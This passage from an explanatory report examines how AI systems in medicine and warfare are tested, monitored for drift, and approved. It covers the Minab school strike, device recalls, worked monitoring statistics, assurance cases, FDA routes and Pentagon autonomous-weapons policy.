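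A UN fact-finding mission published its own conclusions in September. The Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts considered the school building the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile or spillover from the attack on the base. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission as saying that the failure to recognise the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the US had acted recklessly. The White House and the State Department reject the findings. The mission's report is not legally binding, and it is about verification and intent and does not settle what part software played.

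*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame human error. They describe the base as a deliberate target, which analysts choose in advance and keep on a list that the US has built up over decades. Reviewers should have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have requested a computer vision comparison of old and new satellite images, which would have shown new walls and a separate entrance. It is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti concludes that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search turned up the school.

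That last step is too quick, because software compares images or searches the web only if someone sets it to do so, and a language model that summarised the file for a busy officer would have reproduced the label in it. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues more broadly that "human error" is too simple a verdict when software determines which information people see. A system that combines many databases can carry an outdated entry into its recommendation, where it looks as current as the rest. On this argument, commanders have a legal duty to check the system's reliability as well as the target. In an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), Kevin Baker notes that the target package for the school presented it as a military facility, and argues that such packages look complete because they leave out whatever does not fit.

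Software could also plausibly have contributed by speeding up the strikes, even if it made no error of its own. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that more than 13,000 targets were struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If one entry in 1,000 on such a list were as outdated as this one, the campaign would have included about 13 strikes on the wrong kind of building. An army without Maven might have had the same bad entries, but it would have worked through them more slowly, leaving more time to recheck them. Without the Pentagon's report, outsiders cannot tell whether speed contributed.

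More accurate classification or aiming would not have saved the children. According to Amnesty International's evidence, guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 structures in the base. The missiles went where their operators sent them. A perfect image classifier would have correctly labelled the target "building", and a perfect seeker would have matched it to the stored picture and flown into it. The error was in a database entry about the building's use. Testers who scored the targeting system against that database would have counted the strike as a success, because their reference label would have contained the same error.

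### Recalls and incident reports

Medicine has better public records than war, though both are incomplete. The largest study of recalls, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025), linked 60 of 950 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. A US recall can mean a software patch as well as a withdrawal, so the recall count doesn't show how many dangerous products were taken off the market.

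Publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Investors may push these companies to launch products too early, or their products may be in far more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault. The study lacked the data to distinguish between these explanations, because manufacturers rarely publish how often doctors use each device. The 890 devices that were not recalled are not necessarily safe either, since some may have hardly any users to notice a fault.

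In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell, Wang and colleagues examined 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices that had reached the FDA's public database by October 2021. In 82% of them, the main problem was the data going into the device, such as poor images, rather than the algorithm. Only about 7% came from the way people used the device. Those events were roughly four times as likely to harm a patient, though there were fewer than 20 of them, so the ratio is imprecise. These findings still suggest that a hospital investigating an incident should check the scanner and how staff used the device before it examines the algorithm.

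*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all the database's reports about AI devices, and that the reporting system has no good way to record a gradual loss of accuracy. A doctor can report a cracked monitor or a wildly wrong reading, but a fall in sensitivity from 88% to 80% is visible only in the totals, because each missed cancer looks like an ordinary miss.

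### Nine years of kidney predictions

Davis, Lasko and colleagues measured such a change in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). They built seven models, one of them a neural network, to predict which patients in US veterans' hospitals would suffer sudden kidney damage. They trained the models on admissions from 2003 and then, without updating them, tested their predictions on patients from the following nine years.

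All seven models ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, so their AUCs barely changed. But every model increasingly overstated the risk. The regression models did so most, while the neural network's overestimates stayed small and fairly stable. A hospital that gave extra care to everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would have treated more and more patients whose true risk was lower, and it could not have detected the problem from a yearly report of the AUC.

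This result does not show that neural networks resist drift, because the inputs were patient record entries from one health system, where the changes were gradual and unlike those caused by a new scanner or a pandemic. The models also ran only on stored data, so their predictions could not affect care as they would in a working hospital. If a warning leads a doctor to stop a harmful drug and the patient's kidneys recover, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record, so a model that prevents harm can appear to be getting worse.

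### Monitoring a screening network

To notice drift, a hospital has to decide before the network goes live what it will count and what result will make it stop using the network. As an invented example, suppose a breast screening programme examines 1,000 women a week and its network flags 10% of them. The programme's staff would learn how well the network is performing in stages.

| Information | Delay | What it can reveal | Response |
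|---|---|---|---|
| Failed images and share of women flagged | Up to a week | New machine settings, faulty software, different patients | Check the machines; two radiologists read everything meanwhile |
| Radiologists' decisions to call women back | Days | Staff who ignore the flags or follow all of them | Review a sample of cases |
| Laboratory results | Weeks | Share of flags that are cancers | Reconsider the threshold |
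| Cancers diagnosed after a clear result | Up to two years | Cancers the network missed | Withdraw the network if misses exceed a fixed limit |

The weekly check doesn't need any diagnoses. When 100 flags are expected, chance alone will keep the count between 72 and 128 in nearly every week, so the programme investigates any week outside that range. This catches a sudden fault, such as an update to the X-ray machine that doubles the flags, but is poor at catching a slow one. If the true share rises slowly to 11%, weekly counts will exceed the limit so rarely that the programme would wait about 30 weeks on average for an alarm.

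A running total works faster. Each week the programme adds the number of flags above 105 to the previous total, or subtracts the shortfall, and never lets the total go below zero:

*Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 105)*

Here *xₜ* is the number of flags in week *t*. While the true average stays at 100, the total keeps falling back towards zero. If the average rises to 110, the total grows by about five a week and reaches an alarm threshold of 50 after roughly ten weeks. A second total can detect a fall in the average in the same way.

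A change in the number of flags may reflect a change in the women being screened rather than a loss of accuracy. To tell whether accuracy has fallen, the programme needs diagnoses, but the only ones available quickly are for women whom doctors called back. Results from these women can look excellent even as the network misses more cancers.

Those misses come to light only as the women fall ill. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the programme has about 300 a year. If the network normally flags 80% of them, it misses about 60, and chance would rarely push this above 80. If its sensitivity drops to 70%, it misses about 90 a year, and the count has a nearly nine-in-ten chance of exceeding a limit of 80 and exposing the problem. But the complete count takes a year of screening and up to two more years of waiting. By then the network has missed about 90 more cancers than it would have at 80% sensitivity,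 though a radiologist may have caught some of them.

If a second radiologist read a random 10% of the examinations that the network passed, the sample would contain too few cancers for the programme to measure sensitivity sooner. There are normally about 60 cancers among the 45,000 unflagged women, or one in 750. The sample would therefore require 4,500 extra readings a year and contain about six cancers, some of which the radiologist would also miss. It takes less work to rerun the network on a fixed set of old cases with known outcomes after every software change. This detects changes in the network within hours, but not changes in the patients. To check the X-ray machines, staff could X-ray an artificial breast each week, as Alström's group did in its experiment, with enough repeat exposures to average out the wide spread that the group found.

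The last column of the table may be the hardest part, because somebody needs the authority to switch the network off and the hospital needs enough radiologists to manage without it. A programme that bought the network because it was short of radiologists might lack both. Hospitals were slow to drop the first Epic sepsis model after the Michigan test, which suggests that bad results alone are not enough to get software removed.

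### Weapons whose hits nobody checks

Air defence comes closest to having a workable equivalent. An armed force can run a new classifier silently beside the existing system and compare its labels with the confirmed identities of airliners and its own jets. Flight plans and squadron records identify most of these aircraft within a day. Such a trial could have measured how often Patriot's rules classified friendly aircraft as missiles. In peacetime, it can't measure how often a classifier misses hostile missiles, because there are none. Its results may also not hold in war, when pilots fly lower and faster and more transponders are broken.

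For strikes on the ground, the labels available quickly come from satellite or drone pictures, which show whether the missile destroyed the intended building. By that standard, Minab was a hit. Establishing whether the people inside were fighters requires witnesses, hospital lists and investigators on the ground, often in territory that the attacker doesn't control. After Minab, Iran shut down the internet and kept out most foreign journalists, while its state media used the deaths for propaganda. The cases that come to light are also the conspicuous ones. A strike that kills more than 100 children at a school attracts investigators from several countries, but a strike on a wrongly identified house with three people in it may attract none.

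Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. An armed force that wanted to know its error rate would have to investigate a random sample of strikes, including those that nobody had complained about. This could take a long time, since Airwars needed months to document one mistaken strike. If the force investigated a random 300 of the 13,000 targets in Iran and found no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below 1% by the rule of three, which still allows for up to 130 mistaken strikes.

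Because outcomes become known so late, a trigger for stopping would have to rely mostly on what the force can observe before it fires. The force could log the age of the information behind each target, the time a reviewer spent on it, and how often reviewers reject the software's proposals. It could then bar any target whose identity nobody had confirmed within, say, six months. This rule would probably have stopped the strike on the school, whose entry was many years out of date, though it would not show whether the system was accurate. It would also have removed some genuine targets from the list, and commanders at the start of a war would have pressed for exceptions.

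Newcastle University (2026) describes the American system for avoiding civilian casualties, built over more than a decade, as almost totally dismantled. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that cuts to its staff had stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that forces must not strike. People there already knew that the lists were out of date.

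## How the evidence becomes a decision to deploy

Trial results, range tests and incident reports usually belong to different people, and whoever signs the approval may have read only some of them. An assurance case is an attempt to collect the evidence in one document and state what follows from it. Regulators and armed forces then decide, under their own rules, whether the case is strong enough to deploy the system.

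### Claims, arguments and defeaters

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three main parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "this network misses no more cancers than a second radiologist". Evidence consists of facts people can trust, such as trial results. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Nobody can check a claim without its context, which includes the version of the system, where it is used and who uses it.

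Engineers have long written such cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, which they build to a precise specification. Lee and colleagues explain that the cases are harder to write for AI because developers discover what a model can do only after training it, there is often no settled right answer to test it against, and a supplier may update a model that the system's owner believed was fixed.

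Most cases break a large claim into smaller ones, and the doubts about each add up. If a claim depends on five independent sub-claims and a reader is 95% sure of each, the reader should be only 77% sure of the claim.

A defeater is a reason why the argument may fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim it can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". The paper recommends that developers record who found each defeater, in which version, what risk remains after the fix, and what would reopen the question.

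Putting everything in one document can also expose dangers that each specialist team leaves unchecked. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, describes a robot that passes two reviews. A security team looks for ordinary software vulnerabilities, and a safety board checks the mechanical parts. Neither group checks whether a sticker on a wall could make the robot's vision system steer it into someone.

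### A case for a mammogram reader

Suppose a clinic wants to copy the MASAI trial, in which Transpara's score determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. It might claim that this leads to at most 20% more interval cancers than having two radiologists read every mammogram. The context for this claim is Transpara version 1.7, the make of X-ray machine used in the trial, and experienced radiologists.

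| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works | MASAI's ratio of interval cancers, 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18) | The trial had one reading centre | Run the network silently at the clinic first |
| The clinic's images resemble the trial's | About a tenth of examinations score 10 in the silent run | Somebody changes the machine or its settings | Repeat the run after every change |
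| Radiologists still search the whole image | They read before turning on the marks, as in MASAI | Readers may search less when the score is low | Insert old cases with known cancers |
| The clinic would notice a decline | Counts of flags, call-backs and interval cancers | Missed cancers take up to two years to appear | Set a limit in advance for withdrawing the network |

The hardest defeater to answer is the difference between software versions. A clinic buying today would probably get version 2.1, which has done better than 1.7 on stored images but has not been through a trial as large as 1.7's. The clinic could still reasonably go ahead, but its case would rest partly on a prediction of how 2.1 will perform in use, and the clinic should say so.

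### A case for a gun turret

The imaginary anti-drone turret from earlier sections needs a claim that covers both kinds of error. While guarding one base, with a soldier approving every shot, the turret should fire at no more than one harmless object in ten years and stop at least nine in ten attacking drones.

| Sub-claim | Evidence available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The gun never fires into a no-fire sector | A computer check of all 3.2 million directions | Little, provided the direction sensor works |
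| The network mislabels at most 1% of harmless objects | Silent running at the base | The rate in wartime |
| The soldier rejects nearly all wrong labels | Experiments on students and online volunteers | Any test of trained crews with this turret |
| The turret stops nine in ten drones | Firings at stand-in drones | The enemy's next drone |
| It also works at long range, at night and in fog | Simulation | Live firings to validate the simulation |

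The case fails at the third row. In the earlier example of 1,000 harmless objects a year, about four wrongly labelled ones got past the no-fire sectors each year, or about 40 in ten years. To keep wrongful firings to one in that time, soldiers would have to reject 39 of the 40, or 97.5%. In the simulated drone strikes described earlier, most people changed their identification when a robot disagreed, even though its answers were random.

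This gap would be fairly easy to fill. By the rule of three, if a crew rejected about 120 planted errors without approving one, that would support the 97.5% figure, at least in a simulator. Testing can't fully support the claim in the fourth row, because no test can include a drone that the enemy hasn't built yet. A run of 29 successful firings would show a 90% success rate only against the drones on the range. A sound case would therefore have an expiry date, or would lapse when the enemy's drones changed.

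### A published case and a method

Most real assurance cases are confidential, but *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (2025), by Yan Jia, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, is public. It covers Paige Prostate, a network that marks suspicious areas on digital images of biopsy samples. The FDA had authorised the product in 2021, after a study in which 16 pathologists read 527 images and found on average 7.3% more of the cancers with its help. Jia and colleagues argue that such approval may not be enough, because the way a hospital fits the software into its routine can create new hazards. For instance, a result could be attached to the wrong patient's slide, which no test of the network would reveal.

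Habli also helped to write AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that the University of York published in 2021. It builds the argument for a learned component in six stages:

1. Describe the component's job and the system around it.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the network.
3. Justify the data.
4. Justify the choice of model and the way of training it.
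5. Verify the finished model on data its developers did not use.
6. Check that it still meets the requirements once installed.

The second stage is the most useful and the most difficult. The turret's requirement, "Do not shoot at friendly aircraft", has to become something measurable for the network, such as a minimum specificity for objects of a certain size at up to 900 metres, in stated light and weather. If the engineers choose the wrong numbers, the turret can be dangerous even if every later step is correct. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so a team also needs an argument about the gun, the crew and the rules of engagement.

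### "Safe anyway"

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. It also found that the people who wrote the case had treated it as paperwork, because they assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying.

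Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that this is a weakness of the method as well as of one team. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, so Leveson would have them try to show that it is unsafe. The temptation to look for favorable evidence is probably stronger when the network is expensive and a hospital or an air force has already announced it.

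Defenders reply that defeaters build this hostile search into the case, but defeaters help only if someone with a reason to find fault writes them. Gohar and colleagues warn that poor records let developers game an audit and project false confidence. A team can also easily list ten weak objections and answer them all. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases". I think defenders could better reply that a manager who has already decided to buy will do so with or without a written argument, and a written one at least gives an outsider something to attack.

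Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the main claim. The same framework defines assurance as *grounds* for confidence, which is the better test, because the Nimrod's owners were confident in an aircraft that proved unsafe.

### Three routes through the FDA

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a device for a stated purpose, and each hospital then decides whether to use it. A company can take one of three main routes to FDA authorization.

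| Route | When it applies | What the company must show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to it, often from laboratory tests and stored cases | Transpara |
| De Novo | The device is new, with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, often from a clinical study | IDx-DR (2018) |
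| Premarket approval | The risk is high | The same assurance from more demanding evidence, usually including clinical trials | ImageChecker, an early mammography aid (1998) |

Regulators tend to require less evidence as a technology becomes familiar. Software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms once needed premarket approval, but in 2020 the FDA moved it to a lower risk class, where 510(k) clearance is enough. The change makes sense if the risks have turned out to be small, and it spares companies from repeating expensive trials. Lower requirements also help explain why only three of 1,357 AI devices had evidence on patient-centred outcomes.

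Small losses in performance can add up when companies repeatedly justify a new device by its equivalence to the previous one. Suppose reviewers accept a device whose sensitivity is two percentage points below its predecessor's because the difference is within the margin of error. After five such steps, sensitivity could have dropped from 88% to 78% without any single step looking serious. Comparing each new device with the original as well as the latest one would prevent this.

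### Approving changes in advance

Retraining a network normally changes the device, which may then need a new submission to the FDA. Since a 2022 change in the law, a company can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If a later change stays within the plan and passes the tests, the company can release it without a new submission.

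For a mammography network, the plan might allow retraining on images from a new make of X-ray machine if sensitivity and specificity stay above fixed limits on a test set the developers never see. It couldn't cover turning an aid for radiologists into a replacement for them, because that would be a new purpose.

Such a plan needs to limit the number of attempts. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the company tries 20 bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The company would then release that version with the regulator's advance approval.

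### Exams for generative devices

These routes suit a device with one job and a short list of possible answers. A generative device, such as a chatbot that takes a patient's history and suggests a diagnosis, can produce an unlimited variety of text on almost any disease. One idea in the 2026 debate over regulating such devices is to test their competence, much as doctors complete exams and supervised practice before working alone.

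A test can cover many diseases at once, and a company can repeat it after every update. But an exam written for doctors leaves out skills that almost all doctors have. A doctor who can answer a hard question about the heart can almost certainly also tell when a patient is confused, whereas a model that answers it correctly may not. GPT-4 scored 92% on written cases, but the doctors who used it did not do clearly better. A test is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 300 simulated patients, the true rate could still be one in 100. Supervised practice is more convincing than a test because it involves real patients and somebody counts the corrections.

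A doctor can also lose their licence or be sued. The instructions for most diagnostic software leave the decision to the doctor, who is then likely to get much of the blame for errors. This is fair if the doctor can check the software's answer, but less fair if the doctor has 30 seconds and the software is usually right. IDx-DR gives a result without a doctor reading the image, and its maker took out malpractice insurance for it, which gives the company a financial reason to find errors. The maker of a chatbot that merely "supports" a doctor has less financial reason to find them, even if the doctor almost never disagrees with the chatbot.

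### Europe's postponed duties

In the European Union, independent organisations known as notified bodies check most diagnostic software before sale. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, control of data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI in products that already need a safety check, such as medical devices.

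The rules for medical devices still apply to such software during the delay, but for another year a hospital can't count on receiving the extra records on training data. The AI Act does not cover systems made exclusively for military use, so it won't apply to the turret even after the delay ends.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that realistic tests give sufficient confidence in the weapon. It doesn't define "appropriate" numerically or set a minimum time for the operator to think.

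According to Lawfare, the directive only determines when a weapon needs an extra review, although many people believe that it bans some weapons. For weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action, three senior officials must approve the project before formal development, and again before troops receive the weapon.

The turret is exempt from this review while a soldier approves each target, because it counts as semi-autonomous. It would probably still be exempt if the base switched it to fire by itself under supervision, because the directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles and drones. This exception has a good reason, since a three-minute warning leaves no time for a soldier to approve each target. But the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft had the same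 defensive job.

Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how often the review takes place. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the policy, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either no weapon had qualified for review or some had received waivers, which the deputy secretary can grant for urgent military need. In January 2023 an official declined to tell Human Rights Watch (2023) and other groups whether any weapon had been reviewed.

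The text may soon change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, reports that the White House ordered an update within 90 days in a memorandum. Tan argues for modest changes to the definitions.

### Legal reviews and the British rules

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The US hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Each state's own lawyers conduct these reviews and don't have to publish anything.

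Lawyers can review a rifle largely from a description, but to review a learned classifier they need to know how often and where it mistakes civilians for fighters, and whether the crew can tell when it does. The law sets no permitted error rate, so two careful lawyers could reach different conclusions from the same test results. Retraining the network can also make their conclusions out of date, and Article 36 doesn't define how large a change makes a weapon new.

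Britain has joined the protocol. Its policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase is about as flexible as the American one. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence added *JSP 936*, a directive on dependable AI that covers the whole life of a system and makes named senior officers responsible for it. British contractors must also supply a safety case for military equipment. After the Nimrod inquiry, the ministry created a separate aviation regulator so that the people who needed an aircraft in the air no longer judged whether it was safe.

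### Senate bill S. 4697

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* on 8 June 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Armed Services Committee. As introduced, the bill would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, so a defence secretary could not rewrite or ignore those provisions.

It would also close several gaps described above. A weapon whose algorithms, targets or surroundings changed materially would lose its approval and need a new review. Every covered weapon would undergo realistic testing, including with civilians present, even if it came through a fast-track programme. The test office would keep a central record of failures and unintended behaviour, and each weapon would store enough data for investigators to reconstruct an attack.

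The bill keeps the exception for supervised local defence unless the weapon's engagement zone includes a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure. A turret in an empty desert would therefore be exempt from the advance review, while the same turret beside a town would need proof that it can tell military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings. This distinction is sensible because false alarms increase with the number of harmless objects.

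Two of the bill's provisions look weak. The first allows testing of whether operators have time to think and can reject the machine's suggestions, but does not require it, although this is the evidence most needed to justify trusting the turret. The second makes one "designated commander" accountable for each attack or class of attacks, and defines this person as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. That officer could be a general a thousand miles away who has never seen the screen, and making them accountable is useful only if they can get the weapon tested or switched off.

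### Ten projects and three members of staff

Rules also need people to apply them. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and a plan with 64 lines of work in 2022, under the name Responsible AI. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how far the Pentagon had carried them out.

GAO's staff asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, the projects included target recognition and a way of seeing through camouflage. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the answers:

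- Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets.
- Four said their offices had not identified operational risks.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment.

Ten projects are too few to represent the 378 that the department had counted by February 2026, and a missing requirement doesn't prove that a system is unsafe. The third answer is still worrying, because deciding who watches a system is one of the easiest precautions to take. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force respondent also said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. Nobody can write the data part of an AMLAS argument without that information.

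The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 lines of work were unfinished in April. Its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage.

### Geneva

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The US had wanted a slower route to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

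Even a binding text would leave each state to solve most of the problems in this section. An inspector can count missiles, but two turrets with identical hardware may differ only in a software setting that determines whether a soldier must approve each shot. Rules requiring states to keep records of attacks would be easier to check afterwards than rules about what a weapon can do.

### Who decides and who can say no

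| | Diagnostic software in the US | American weapon | British weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The FDA on sale, the hospital on use | The armed service, plus three senior officials if the directive requires it | The Ministry of Defence |
| Who checks | FDA reviewers and sometimes outside researchers | Military testers and lawyers, and the Pentagon's test office for some programmes | The ministry's own lawyers and safety regulators |
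| What the public sees | A summary for each cleared device, recalls and incident reports | Policies and a few totals | Policies |
| What can stop it | Refusal, recall, lawsuits, or a hospital that switches it off | A failed review, a commander, or Congress withholding money | A failed safety case or legal review, or a minister |

The largest difference is in the second row. Researchers at the University of Michigan could test Epic's sepsis model and publish the result without Epic's approval, because their hospital had the software and the patients' records. No university can do that with a target recogniser. For weapons, the buyer, the tester and the user all work for the same department, and the people most exposed to a weapon's mistakes live in another country and can't refuse its use.

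Many people in the medical system can reject a model, but someone still has to do so, as the slow retirement of the first Epic model showed.

### Speed and delay

Waiting for more evidence probably also leads to some deaths. In MASAI, screening with the network found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If that rate held in a programme that screens 500,000 women a year, waiting three years for the results of a larger trial would mean about 2,100 fewer cancers found at screening. Some of those cancers would never have caused harm, and nobody has shown how many deaths the others would cause.

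The military argument is similar. A base without a working defence against drones may lose soldiers to an enemy attack while testers look for foggy conditions in which to test one. In a memo of 5 November 2026, the US defence secretary told officials to record every delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force had already said that the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

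An invented example shows when each side is right. A new system has an 80% chance of being good, in which case it saves 10 lives a month, and a 20% chance of being bad, in which case it costs 20. It will stay in service for 60 months. A test that always reveals the truth takes 12 of those months. If people deploy the system at once and withdraw a bad one after *d* months, the expected number of lives saved is

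*0.8 × 10 × 60 − 0.2 × 20 × d = 480 − 4d*

If they test first, it is 0.8 × 10 × 48 = 384. The two are equal when *d* is 24 months. Deploying at once is better unless users would take more than two years to discover a bad system.

The case for rapid deployment is therefore strongest where errors show up soon and somebody is counting them. Software that measures a heart chamber may qualify, since doctors can compare its figures with their own the same day. A screening network is a borderline case, because missed cancers take up to two years to appear. When a turret misses a drone, the failure is obvious at once, but a system that picks buildings from a list might repeat the same mistake throughout a war. Under the Pentagon's memo, officials would have to consider the harm caused by delay. The decision would have a fairer basis if they also had to record every friendly or civilian object that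 the equipment wrongly labelled as a threat, even if nobody fired at it.
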